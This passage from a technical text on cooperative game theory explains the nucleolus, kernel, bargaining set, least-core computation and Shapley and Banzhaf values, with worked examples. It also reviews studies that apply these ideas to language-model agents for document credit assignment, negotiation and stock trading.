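The core can also contain many divisions, and agents then need a way to choose among them. The carriers could agree on 0.39, 0.39 and 0.10, for example, or on 0.60, 0.20 and 0.08. The nucleolus, introduced by David Schmeidler, selects a single division. The excess of a coalition C is v(C) − x(C), the amount the coalition would gain by leaving. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

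For the carriers, the first step determines carrier 3's payoff, x₃. Carrier 3 saves nothing alone, so its excess is −x₃. Carriers 1 and 2 share the remaining 0.88 − x₃ and could save 0.76 without carrier 3, so their excess is x₃ − 0.12. The larger of these two excesses is smallest when x₃ = 0.06. Both are then −0.06, which means that carrier 3 alone, or carriers 1 and 2 together, would lose 0.06 by leaving.

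Carriers 1 and 2 now have 0.82 to share. The next largest excesses are −x₂, for carrier 2 alone, and x₂ − 0.64, for carriers 1 and 3 together. They are equal when x₂ = 0.32, which gives the payoffs (0.50, 0.32, 0.06).

The nucleolus exists and is unique if some division of the structure's value gives every agent at least what it could earn alone. It is in the core whenever the core is non-empty. In the changed game, where the core is empty, the nucleolus is the least-core division, (30, 40, 28, 52). A computer can find the nucleolus by solving a sequence of linear programmes, but each programme has a constraint for every coalition.

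### The kernel and how to reach it

The kernel is based on comparing agents in pairs. Let s(i, j) be the largest excess of any coalition that contains agent i but not agent j. This is the most i could gain over its current payoff by joining a coalition without j, if its new partners received what they get now. If s(i, j) is greater than s(j, i), agent i has a credible claim to some of j's payoff, unless j already gets only what it could earn alone. A division is in the kernel if no agent has such a claim against another member of its coalition. The kernel contains the nucleolus, so it is non-empty whenever the nucleolus exists.

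Richard Stearns found a way to reach the kernel through side payments. At each step:

1. Compute s(i, j) for every pair of agents in the same coalition.
2. Find the pair with the largest difference s(i, j) − s(j, i).
3. Agent j pays agent i half the difference, or less if the full payment would leave j with less than it could earn alone.

A payment of d lowers s(i, j) by d and can raise s(j, i) by at most d, so half the difference never overshoots.

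Suppose the three carriers start with an equal split of about 0.293 each. Without carrier 3, carrier 1 could join carrier 2 for an excess of 0.173. Without carrier 1, carrier 3's best option is to work alone, with an excess of −0.293. The difference is 0.467, so carrier 3 pays carrier 1 half of that, or 0.233. Carrier 2 has an equally strong claim against carrier 3, but the result is the same whichever of them collects first. The payoffs are now 0.527, 0.293 and 0.060. Carrier 2 has a small claim against carrier 1, which pays it 0.027. The final payoffs are (0.50, 0.32, 0.06), which is again the nucleolus.

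In larger games the payments may keep shrinking without reaching zero, so programs stop when all the differences are small enough. Airiau gives a bound of n · log₂(δ/(ε · V)) payments, where δ is the largest difference at the start, V is the structure's total value and ε is the permitted difference as a fraction of V. Computing each payment takes about n · 2^n steps, because every coalition may affect some agent's best option. With 20 agents and a starting difference a thousand times the permitted one, the bound is about 200 payments, which take about four billion steps in total. Some programs consider only coalitions of limited size, which requires far fewer steps per payment but may leave out an agent's best alternative.

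### The bargaining set

A division is outside the core if any group could gain by leaving, even if the departure would quickly fail. The bargaining set is less strict and includes a division if every objection to it has an answer. Agent i objects to agent j by proposing a coalition without j in which every member gets more than now. Agent j answers by proposing a coalition without i in which every member gets at least their current payoff, and any whom i had invited get at least what i offered.

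Suppose agent 3 gets 30 and agent 4 gets 50 in the changed game. Agent 4 can object by offering agent 1 33 and keeping 51 of the 84 that {1,4} earns. To answer, agent 3 would have to match the 33 and keep its own 30, which requires 63, but {1,3} earns only 60. No other coalition helps agent 3, so the objection stands.

If agents 3 and 4 get 28 and 52 instead, agent 4 must keep more than 52 to gain, so it must offer agent 1 less than 32. Agent 3 can match any such offer and keep 28. The same argument works in the other direction, so (30, 40, 28, 52) is in the bargaining set, even though the core is empty. The bargaining set contains the core and the kernel, so it is nonempty whenever the kernel is.

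### Computing a stable division

Finding a division in the least core is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear conditions:

minimise ε, subject to x(C) = v(C) for every C in the structure, and x(C) ≥ v(C) − ε for every other coalition C.

It has only n + 1 unknowns but 2^n − 1 conditions, more than a million for 20 agents. Few of these conditions usually matter, so programs add them only when they need them. This method, constraint generation, works as follows:

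1. Start with the conditions for a few coalitions, such as the single agents.
2. Solve the linear programme with these conditions only.
3. Search for a coalition that falls short by more than the current ε.
4. If there is one, add its condition and return to step 2. Otherwise the division is optimal.

In the changed game, suppose we require ε ≥ 0 and the first solution gives agents 3 and 4 payoffs of 35 and 45. Agents 1 and 4 then receive 9 less than the 84 they could earn together. After we add a condition for {1,4}, the program might return 26 and 54, which leaves {1,3} short by 4. Adding a condition for {1,3} gives 28 and 52 with ε = 2, and no coalition is short by more than 2. The program needed conditions for only two of the larger coalitions.

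The third step is the hard one. If it can be done in polynomial time, the ellipsoid method, a related technique, solves the whole problem in polynomial time.

Lee and colleagues use constraint generation to choose the coalition structure and the payoffs together. In their games, computing a coalition's value means solving an integer programme, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Their method finds the most underpaid group and its best plan in a single programme, so it doesn't have to compute every coalition's value first. With 30 players, it came within 1% of a proven upper bound after evaluating 766 of about a billion coalition values.

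The most underpaid group isn't always the best one to add, because a group's condition in these programmes applies only when all its members are in the same coalition, which is rare for large groups. Lee and colleagues therefore check every group inside coalitions of up to nine players. In larger coalitions, they search only for the most underpaid group.

### Difficulty for different formats

How hard it is to find an underpaid coalition depends on how the agents record the values. In this table, the grand coalition forms unless the row says otherwise:

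| Format | Is a given division in the core? | Is the core non-empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted graph without negative weights | Polynomial | Always |
| Weighted graph with any weights | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Marginal contribution net | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Weighted voting game | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Weighted voting game, any coalition structure | coNP-complete | NP-hard |

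A weighted graph without negative weights gives a convex game, because an agent joining a larger coalition has at least as many links to its members. With negative weights, the game is not convex. Marginal contribution nets can express every weighted graph, so the same problems are at least as hard for them.

When the core is empty, there is a short proof that it is, just as there is for an unstable division. If linear conditions on n unknowns contradict one another, some n + 1 of them are enough to produce a contradiction, so the proof needs only those conditions. In the changed game, the conditions for {2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {3,4} contradict the requirement that the payoffs add up to 150.

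Testing for the bargaining set seems harder still, since it means checking that for every objection there is an answer. According to *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008), Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved that testing on weighted graphs is NP-hard and conjectured that it is among the hardest problems of this "for every, there is" form.

**Weighted voting games.** If the grand coalition forms, the core is non-empty exactly when some agent has a veto, meaning that no coalition can win without it. If no agent has a veto, the others can exclude any agent that receives a positive payoff, win without it and share everything. In the parliament with parties of 40, 30, 22 and 9 seats and a quota of 51, no party has a veto. With a quota of 62, the largest party has one, because the other three have only 61 seats in total. The only stable division then gives the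 largest party everything, which is hardly fair.

Allowing several coalitions to win at once can restore stability. With four agents of weight 2 and a quota of 4, nobody has a veto, but the agents can form two winning pairs and give each agent ½. Any winning coalition has at least two members, who already receive at least 1 in total, so it cannot gain by leaving. In general, checking whether a division is stable requires finding the group with the lowest total payoff that reaches the quota. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is easy when the weights are small whole numbers but hard when they are very large.

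Computing the cost of stability of the grand coalition is also coNP-complete for weighted voting games. But Bachrach and colleagues found that paying each agent its weight divided by the quota, up to a maximum of 1, gives stable payoffs that add up to at most twice the smallest stable total. In the parliament with a quota of 51, these payoffs total 101/51, or about 1.98. Paying ½ to each of the three larger parties would take only 1.5.

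### Language models that look for underpaid groups

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, May 2026) uses a language model for the hard step of constraint generation. The agents are the creators of documents that an AI system reads before it answers a question. A group of documents has value 1 if the model can answer correctly from them alone, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to divide a payment of 1 among the creators according to the least core.

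Each test of a group took two calls to Gemini 3 Flash, one to answer the question and one to grade the answer. The experiments used 32 questions from each of two collections, BrowseComp-Plus and a synthetic set, with 32 documents per question. Some documents were enough to answer the question alone, some held part of the answer, and others were irrelevant. The baseline tested 4,096 random groups and then solved the linear programme once. Constraint generation tested groups in batches of 64, chosen at random or by asking the model which groups were likely to be receiving too little, and stopped when no group in a batch violated its constraint.

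To compare the results, Harris and colleagues drew another 4,096 random groups and measured the shortfall that only 1% of them exceeded. On BrowseComp-Plus, constraint generation with random batches matched the baseline's shortfall of 0.64 with a median of about 2,200 calls instead of 8,192. On the synthetic questions, the shortfalls were 0.47 and 0.48, with a similar reduction in calls. When the model proposed the groups, the median fell to between 64 and 145 calls, but the shortfalls ranged from 0.51 to 0.80. Asking the model for a division in a single call, without testing any groups, gave shortfalls within about 20% of the baseline on BrowseComp-Plus and 10% on the synthetic questions.

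Shortfalls of around half the payment don't necessarily mean that the methods failed. If two documents each contain the whole answer, each alone is worth the full payment of 1, so even the best possible division leaves both short by ½.

The methods also made different mistakes. The random baseline gave some credit to 72% of the irrelevant documents, because these documents often appeared in groups that also contained a useful one. When the model proposed the groups, at most 2% of the irrelevant documents received credit, but up to 47% of the documents that were sufficient on their own received none.

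The random test groups are a weak check of stability because they contain 16 of the 32 documents on average, while the most underpaid groups are often small. The chance that 4,096 random groups include even one with three or fewer documents is below 1%. The measured shortfalls may therefore be too low, and the comparison may underrate methods that look for small groups. With ten documents per question, the baseline could test nearly every group. On a representative question of that size, constraint generation reached the same shortfall of 0.5 in 30 to 60 calls, while the baseline took about 1,000.

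Rare errors in the estimated values can also matter a great deal. Suppose 32 creators are split into two halves, and a group is worth 1 if it contains the whole first half and 0 otherwise. Paying everything to the first half is then stable. If the model also assigns a value of 1 to groups that contain the whole second half, it is wrong for only about one group in 65,000, but the estimated least-core shortfall rises from 0 to ½. Harris and colleagues proved that the error in this shortfall is at most the largest average error in the values over all balanced ways of choosing a group at random, where "balanced" means that every creator is equally likely to be included. In this example the bound is 16/17, well above the actual error of ½. It comes from choosing uniformly among 17 groups: the first half, which the model values correctly, and the 16 groups made of the second half plus all but one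 of the first, which it values incorrectly.

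## Dividing payoffs by contribution

A stable division can look unfair. In the parliament with parties of 40, 30, 22 and 9 seats and a quota of 62, the core gives everything to the largest party, although it needs the second or third largest to win. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the payoff according to what each agent contributes, but an agent's contribution depends on which agents have already joined. For example, carrier 2 adds 0.76 to the savings when it joins carrier 1, but only 0.01 when it joins carrier 3.

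### Averaging over arrival orders

Suppose the agents arrive one at a time and each receives the value it adds on arrival. The Shapley value is an agent's average payment over all possible orders. Three carriers can arrive in six orders:

| Order | Carrier 1 adds | Carrier 2 adds | Carrier 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.12 |
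| 2, 3, 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average | 0.457 | 0.342 | 0.082 |

Every row adds up to 0.88, so the averages do too. No pair of carriers could save more than it receives here, so this division is also in the core. It differs a little from the nucleolus, which gave the carriers 0.50, 0.32 and 0.06.

Many orders lead to the same calculation, because an agent's added value depends only on who came before it, not on the sequence in which they came. Agent i finds exactly the members of C already present in |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! orders, since the earlier agents can arrive in any sequence and so can the later ones. The Shapley value of agent i is therefore

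φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], over all sets C of other agents, including the empty set.

In the parliament, the second-largest party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if it joins after the largest party and before the third-largest. This happens in one order out of six, so its Shapley value is 1/6. The third-largest party also gets 1/6, the largest gets 2/3, and the party with 9 seats gets nothing.

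### Why these four axioms allow only one answer

The Shapley value has four properties, which Elkind and colleagues state as follows:

1. Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the value of the grand coalition.
2. Null player: an agent that never adds anything gets nothing.
3. Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
4. Additivity: if the agents play two games, their payoffs in the combined game are the sums of their payoffs in the two separate games.

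The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. The proof starts with games in which a coalition earns a fixed amount d if it contains every member of some group T, and nothing otherwise. Agents outside T never add anything, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal payoffs. Under efficiency, the payoffs add up to d, so each member of T gets d/|T|.

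Every game is a sum of such simple games. The amount d(T) for each coalition T is v(T) minus the amounts assigned to the smaller coalitions inside T, computed from the smallest coalitions up. For the carriers, the pairs get 0.76, 0.24 and 0.01. These add up to 1.01, but all three carriers together save only 0.88, so the amount for the trio is −0.13. By additivity, carrier 1 must get half of 0.76, half of 0.24 and a third of −0.13, which is 0.457, as in the table. The first three axioms fix the payoffs in each simple game and the fourth requires adding them up, so only one division satisfies all four.

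### Objections to additivity

The first three axioms are easy to accept, but additivity is harder to defend. Airiau repeats a textbook's objection that when two games are combined, agents may behave in ways unrelated to how they would in either game alone.

The objection matters when agents can choose their coalitions. Suppose two agents earn 1 each on a first job if they work separately and nothing if they work together. On a second job, they earn nothing separately and a total of 4 together. The best totals are 2 and 4, so an additive rule that shares out the best total would have to pay 6 in the combined game. But if the agents must choose one grouping for both jobs, they can earn at most 4. Béal, Casajus and colleagues proved in *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (2019) that no additive rule can always share out the total of the best coalition structure.

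In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) justified the Shapley value for superadditive games by replacing the additivity and null-player axioms with strong monotonicity, which requires that an agent's payoff not fall if its contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property. The nucleolus lacks it. An agent's nucleolus payoff can fall even when the only change is that the grand coalition earns more, so the agent might prefer the whole group to do worse.

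### When several coalitions form

The original formula divides the value of the grand coalition, which is 140 in the four-agent game, into payoffs of (29.17, 35, 26.67, 49.17). Agents 1 and 2 would do better alone, earning 30 and 40. This cannot happen in a superadditive game, because an agent adds to any coalition it joins at least what it earns alone.

In *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, Aumann and Drèze take the coalition structure as given and apply the Shapley value formula within each coalition, ignoring all other agents. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies the four Shapley axioms when each coalition must share exactly its own value and symmetry applies only to members of the same coalition.

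In the best structure, agents 1 and 2 work alone and get 30 and 40, while agents 3 and 4 work together. Agent 3 adds 25 if it arrives before agent 4 and 35 if it arrives after, an average of 30. Agent 4 adds 45 if it arrives first and 55 if it arrives second, an average of 50. The Aumann-Drèze value is therefore (30, 40, 30, 50), which is the only division in the core.

The agreement is a coincidence, because the core depends on what agents 3 and 4 could each earn with agent 1 and the Aumann-Drèze value does not. If {1,4} were worth 82 and {1,3} were worth 58, the only stable division would be (30, 40, 28, 52). The Aumann-Drèze value would still be (30, 40, 30, 50), so agents 1 and 4 could gain by leaving to form {1,4}.

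Alonso-Meijide, Carreras and colleagues (2014), in *The proportional partitional Shapley value*, take outsiders into account by dividing each coalition's value in proportion to its members' Shapley values in the whole game. For agents 3 and 4 these are 26.67 and 49.17, so they get 28.13 and 51.87 of their 80. Agents 1 and 3 now get a total of 58.13 but could earn 60 together, so taking outsiders into account makes the division less stable in this game.

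Paying by contribution can also affect which coalitions form. Aumann and Drèze give an example, due to Michael Maschler, in which an agent alone earns nothing, any pair earns 8 and all three agents together earn 9. The Shapley value gives each agent 3 in the grand coalition but 4 in a pair. Two agents who meet first therefore have good reason to make a deal without the third, even though this lowers the total payoff from 9 to 8.

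### Sharing the best total among everyone

If agents can pay each other across coalitions, they can pool the 150 from the best structure and divide it by contribution. Béal and colleagues do this by applying the formula to f, which gives each group the highest total its members can reach by dividing themselves into coalitions.

In the four-agent game, agent 2 always adds 40 to f, so it gets 40. Agent 1 adds 35 if it arrives between agents 3 and 4, because it can then pair with whichever is already there. Otherwise it adds only the 30 it earns alone. It arrives between them in a third of the orders, so it gets the average, 31⅔. The same method gives 29⅙ to agent 3 and 49⅙ to agent 4.

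Agents 3 and 4 together earn 80 but receive only 78⅓. The other 1⅔ goes to agent 1, which works alone, as credit for partnerships that don't form in the best structure. Agents 3 and 4 would do better to leave and keep their 80, so this division is unstable.

This division does have a different kind of balance, in that any two agents lose equally from each other's departure. If agent 4 left the game, agent 3's payoff would fall from 29⅙ to 27½. If agent 3 left, agent 4's payoff would fall by the same 1⅔, from 49⅙ to 47½. Béal and colleagues proved that no other way of sharing the best total always has this property.

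They also studied a second rule, which starts with the Shapley value of v and divides the extra value of the best structure equally. The best structure earns 10 more than the grand coalition, so each agent gets 2.5 more than before. This table compares the five divisions:

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Who could gain by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of v | 29.17 | 35 | 26.67 | 49.17 | Agent 1, agent 2 and five larger coalitions |
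| Aumann-Drèze value | 30 | 40 | 30 | 50 | Nobody |
| Proportional shares | 30 | 40 | 28.13 | 51.87 | {1,3} |
| Shapley value of f | 31.67 | 40 | 29.17 | 49.17 | {3,4} |
| Shapley value of v plus 2.5 | 31.67 | 37.50 | 29.17 | 51.67 | Agent 2 |

The Shapley value is always in the core of a convex game, but f is not convex, because agent 1 adds 35 to agent 3 or agent 4 alone and only 30 to the two together. The Shapley value can also be in the core of a game that isn't convex. This happens in the carriers' game, where carrier 3 adds 0.24 to carrier 1 but only 0.12 to carriers 1 and 2 together. When a game isn't convex, agents have to compute the Shapley value and then check it against each coalition's value.

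### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index also averages an agent's added value, but it gives every set of other agents the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], over all sets C of other agents.

An agent's Banzhaf index is its expected contribution if each other agent decides by a coin toss whether to join. In the parliament with a quota of 62, the largest party can join eight possible sets of other parties, and it turns six of them from losing to winning, so its index is 3/4. The next two parties have an index of 1/4 each, and the smallest has 0.

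These numbers add up to 5/4, so they cannot be used directly to divide a payment of 1. The total can also be far too small. If ten agents earn 1 only when all take part, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf index of 1/512. Dividing each index by the total makes the shares add up to 1 and gives the parties 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 0, but the result is no longer additive. The index is better suited to measuring voting power than to sharing money.

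### Exact calculation

In general, the Shapley value for n agents depends on all 2^n − 1 coalition values. With 20 agents, there are about a million of these values, and the formula needs about 10.5 million differences between them. A computer can calculate those differences in well under a second, but working out the coalition values usually takes much longer.

A compact representation can avoid listing every coalition's value, but computing Shapley values is still hard in some formats. In a weighted voting game, even deciding whether an agent's Shapley value is zero is coNP-complete. An agent of weight w has a positive value only if some set of other agents has a total weight between q − w and q − 1, where q is the quota, and finding such a set is a version of subset sum. Computing the exact value is #P-hard because it requires counting these sets.

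The counting is easy when the weights are small whole numbers. A program can build a table of how many sets of other agents have each combination of size and total weight, adding one agent at a time. With 50 parties, 600 seats and a quota of 301, this takes roughly 700,000 additions per party, and the program never has to list the more than 500 trillion sets that the other 49 parties can form.

In a **weighted graph**, each agent's Shapley value is what it can earn alone plus half the total weight of its links, because each link is one of the simple games from the proof, with two agents who share its weight equally. The formula also holds for negative weights, although they make stability hard to test.

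**Marginal contribution nets** are also easy if each rule only lists agents that must be present or absent. By additivity, a program can divide the number of each rule separately and add up the results. Suppose a rule with number w requires p agents to be present and m agents to be absent. Each of the p agents gets

w × (p − 1)! m! / (p + m)!,

because it activates the rule when it arrives after the other required agents and before all the forbidden ones. If there are forbidden agents, each of them gets

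−w × p! (m − 1)! / (p + m)!,

because it cancels the rule when it is the first of them to arrive after all the required agents.

The three rules used earlier give these results:

| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b: 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| b: 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a and not c: 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

The payoffs sum to 7, the value of all three agents together. Agent c would receive −1.5, although it could stay alone and earn 0. Agents a and b could earn 10 without c, so they would also prefer it to stay out. The formula divides the value of the grand coalition even when that coalition should not form.

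Elkind and colleagues report that the calculation remains efficient for richer conditions if each agent appears only once in a rule. It becomes hard with arbitrary conditions.

### Estimating the value from random orders

When no shortcut is available, agents can sample arrival orders at random and average each agent's contribution over them. The contributions in each order add up to the value of the grand coalition, so the estimated payoffs do too.

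Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of orders needed. Suppose an agent's contributions all lie in an interval of width R. After m random orders, the probability that its estimate is wrong by at least ε is at most

2 × exp(−2mε²/R²).

To make all n estimates accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

m ≥ R² × ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²).

For 20 agents, an error of 5% of R and a 95% chance that all the estimates are accurate, this gives 1,337 orders. Each order needs at most 20 coalition values, so the agents compute at most 26,740 values instead of more than a million.

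An error of 5% may still be too large. If 20 agents share a payment of 1 in a voting game, the average payoff is 0.05, so the error could be as large as the payoff. Reducing the error to 1% requires sampling 25 times as many orders, or about 33,400, and computing up to 668,000 coalition values, which saves little compared with computing all of them. With 30 agents, the same accuracy requires about 1.1 million values out of more than a billion, so sampling saves much more as the group grows.

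Agents can often estimate the Shapley value more accurately by pairing each random order with its reverse. If agent i arrives after agent j in one order, it arrives before j in the other, so the average gives it exactly half of what the two gain as a pair. In a weighted graph, a single order and its reverse therefore give the exact Shapley value. For the carriers, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 give averages of 0.435, 0.385 and 0.06, which are fairly close to the true values of 0.457, 0.342 and 0.082. The error comes entirely from the −0.13 term that involves all three carriers.

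Another method uses a simpler game g that resembles v and has an easily computed Shapley value. The agents calculate the payoffs for g exactly and use sampling only for the difference v − g. Because the Shapley value is additive, the values for g and v − g sum to the value for v. If g contains only the carriers' pairwise savings, each contribution to v − g is either 0 or −0.13, whereas contributions to v range from 0 to 0.87. The number of sampled orders required by Hoeffding's bound grows with the square of this range, so it falls by a factor of about 45. The agents can find g by fitting a model to coalitions they have already valued, but they should estimate the difference from new samples because reusing the old ones can bias the result.

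Ketchpel's bilateral Shapley value takes much less computation, but the payoffs depend on how the coalition formed. According to Airiau, it treats the process as a series of mergers between two groups and applies the two-agent formula at each merger, working backwards from the final coalition. If carriers 1 and 2 merge first and carrier 3 joins later, the payoffs are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.06. If carriers 1 and 3 merge first, the payoffs are 0.28, 0.32 and 0.28, so carrier 3 would get more than four times as much by joining earlier.

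### Language models that negotiate their shares

When the agents are language models, valuing a coalition can mean rerunning the whole task with only its members. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the models reason about contributions and negotiate payments. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others and proposes a payment accordingly. After the task, each agent estimates its contribution from the record of what happened, and the agents negotiate again over the final shares.

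In the simplest test, one agent must pay 1 to pull a lever so that another can open a door and gain 10. Without a payment, neither has a reason to pull the lever. The pair earns 9, so the Shapley value gives each agent 4.5. To reach that split, the agent at the door pays the other 5.5. Hua and colleagues tested four versions with the model DeepSeek-v3. Agents that could not negotiate always failed, and those that negotiated in the ordinary way succeeded only occasionally. Agents that reasoned about contributions before the task cooperated, but their payoffs were often unfair. Only the full method produced both cooperation and payoffs close to 4.5 each.

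The formula that Hua and colleagues give for the final estimate doesn't compute the Shapley value. Every term contains the same number, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without the agent. The weights add up to 1, so the result is that number. In the lever game, each agent would claim the full 9, for a total of 18, and they would have to negotiate to settle the conflict.

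A second test was a game in which four heroes had ten turns to defeat a monster. Attacking earned a hero a personal reward of 2, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earned only 0.5. The recorded damage was enough to defeat the monster in eight of nine runs with the full method, but in none of the nine with ordinary negotiation. With ordinary negotiation, the heroes seldom drew the monster's attacks and had to spend more turns healing.

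Hua and colleagues then compared the negotiated shares of the reward with "expected" shares. For the first and third difficulty levels, these match each hero's share of all the damage dealt, health restored and damage blocked, averaged over three runs. This benchmark treats every point as equally valuable and ignores whether the team would have survived without a particular hero. The average differences from it, in percentage points, were:

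| Difficulty | Reasoning before the task only | Full method | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Level 2 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Level 3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The last column is useful because the heroes' expected shares were all between 22% and 30%. The full method was clearly better than an equal split at level 1, but only slightly better at level 2. The evidence that the method helps agents cooperate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it measures their contributions.

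The third test simulated a software company. For a program that calculates body mass index, the agents acting as chief technology officer and programmer each received 25% of the reward, although a project-management formula gave contributions of 5–12% for the officer and 31–47% for the programmer. For a painting program, most shares fell within the formula's ranges, but these ranges were wide and again came from fixed weights for code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Neither test ran the smaller teams needed to calculate an agent's Shapley value.

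### Running every useful team

In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) did run the smaller teams. Their system trades shares using seven agents. Three analysts study news, prices and company accounts. Three more agents use these analyses to make an optimistic, a pessimistic and a neutral case, and a trader makes the decision. Every five trading days, the system computes each agent's Shapley value. If the lowest value is below a threshold, a language model reviews that agent's good and bad results and adds advice to the agent's instructions. The agents receive no payments, so stability isn't an issue.

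The value of a team is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Running all 128 subsets separately would take 448 model calls for each decision. Xia and colleagues reduce this in two ways:

1. A team without the trader, without an analyst or without an agent in the middle layer cannot produce a decision, so its value is 0. That leaves 7 × 7 = 49 teams, which would take 217 calls if run separately.
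2. Teams reuse one another's intermediate results. The three analysts run once each, the three middle agents run once for each of the 7 sets of analysts, and the trader runs once for each of the 49 teams. The total is 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 calls.

This gives the exact Shapley value if each agent always produces the same output from the same input. The experiments used the model GLM-4-Flash with its randomness setting at zero. If outputs varied, the system would need repeated runs to separate an agent's contribution from chance. Sampling random arrival orders would not help with a team this small, since Hoeffding's bound requires more than a thousand orders even at an error of 5%.

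The 73 calls are still over ten times the seven that the full team needs to make a decision. The number of calls also still grows exponentially with the size of the layers. With ten agents in each of the first two layers, the trader alone would run 1,046,529 times.

Xia and colleagues tested the system on four technology stocks over two three-month periods. These were the returns, in percent:

| Stock | HiveMind, Oct–Dec 2024 | Fixed instructions | Buy and hold | HiveMind, Jan–Mar 2025 | Fixed instructions | Buy and hold |
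|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 27.6 | 27.1 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 | −10.6 |
| Meta | 13.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 | −3.8 |
| Microsoft | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 12.6 | 8.3 | −9.5 |
| Nvidia | 22.6 | 14.8 | 17.5 | −21.8 | −41.7 | −20.7 |

HiveMind beat the same team with fixed instructions in all eight cases, though by only half a percentage point for Apple in 2024. Four related stocks over six months are a small sample for a trading strategy. More importantly for judging the Shapley value, no comparison system rewrote the instructions of a random agent or of each agent in turn, so the gains may come from regularly revising instructions, whichever agent the system chooses.

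The agent with the lowest Shapley value may also not be the weakest. Suppose all 49 working teams had the same Sharpe ratio, whichever analysts and middle agents they included. The trader would get about 64% of that ratio because no team can work without it, and the other six agents would get about 6% each. The trader would therefore have the highest value if the ratio were positive and the lowest if it were negative. With a ratio of −1, the trader's value would be −0.64, and the system would rewrite the trader's instructions even if poor analysis caused the losses.

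## When coalitions affect one another or share members

The methods described so far assume that a coalition's value depends only on its members, and that each agent belongs to exactly one coalition. Both assumptions could fail for carriers. If two carriers merge and undercut a third, the third earns less even though it has changed nothing. A carrier with ten lorries could also send six to one coalition and four to another.

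### Values that depend on outsiders

A partition function w(C, CS) gives coalition C a separate value in each coalition structure CS that contains it. *On Representing Coalitional Games with Externalities*, by Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues, gives an example with three agents, which could be drug companies. If two of the companies develop a drug together, they weaken the third's position.

| Structure | Value of each coalition | Total |
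|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 11.1, 9.9, 15 | 36 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 18, 10 | 28 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 12, 8 | 20 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 13, 9 | 22 |
| {1,2,3} | 12 | 12 |

If companies 1 and 2 merge, company 3's value falls from 15 to 10. The merger also reduces the combined earnings of companies 1 and 2 from 21 to 18.

Value calculation now requires ten values instead of seven. To count them for n agents, suppose a newcomer joins one coalition in an existing structure. Each choice of structure and coalition corresponds to one value of w and produces a different structure of n + 1 agents in which the newcomer isn't alone. The number of values is therefore the Bell number for n + 1 minus the Bell number for n. For four agents this is 52 − 15 = 37. For 20 agents it is about 4.2 × 10^14, and storing them at eight bytes per value would take 3.4 million gigabytes.

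Compact representations therefore matter even more here. One of Michalak and colleagues' formats stores each coalition's value when all outsiders work alone, plus an adjustment for every other grouping of the outsiders. For company 3, the value is 15 and the adjustment is −5. The format saves space only if the adjustments follow a pattern. If they depended only on the number of outside coalitions, the format would need about 10.5 million values for 20 agents.

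### Restoring guarantees for a partial search

Without externalities, a coalition has the same value in every structure that contains it, so examining some structures gives information about others. Externalities remove this information because a coalition's value can change from one structure to the next. Even if only one structure is left unexamined, it could be any number of times better than the rest, so no partial search can guarantee how close its result is to the best structure. Dynamic programming also fails, because the best way to divide a group may change when the agents outside it regroup.

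*Coalition Structure Generation in Multi-Agent Systems with Positive and Negative Externalities* (Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, 2009) showed that guarantees are possible if all externalities have the same sign. Externalities are negative if a merger never raises the value of any other coalition, as when merged firms take customers from their rivals, and positive if a merger never lowers it, as when countries agree to cut pollution and their neighbours get cleaner air.

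With negative externalities, a coalition is worth most when all outsiders work alone and least when they form a single coalition. This is because we can get from the first situation to the second by merging outsiders step by step, and no step raises the coalition's value. With positive externalities, the two extremes swap places. A search can therefore find the highest possible value of every coalition by examining a limited set of structures:

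| Externalities | Structures to examine | Number | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | One or two coalitions | 2^(n−1) | 1/n |
| Negative | One coalition of any size, everyone else alone | 2^n − n | 1/⌈n/2⌉ |

(The papers give the second number as 2^n − n + 1, which is one too many.) With positive externalities, the guarantee rises to 1/⌈n/2⌉ if the search also examines the structures with two single agents and one coalition of everyone else. For 20 agents, examining these 190 extra structures doubles the guarantee from 5% to 10%.

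Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues (2012), in *Anytime coalition structure generation in multi-agent systems with positive or negative externalities*, give an example with four agents and negative externalities. It is a different game from the one used in earlier sections. These are the values of its pairs:

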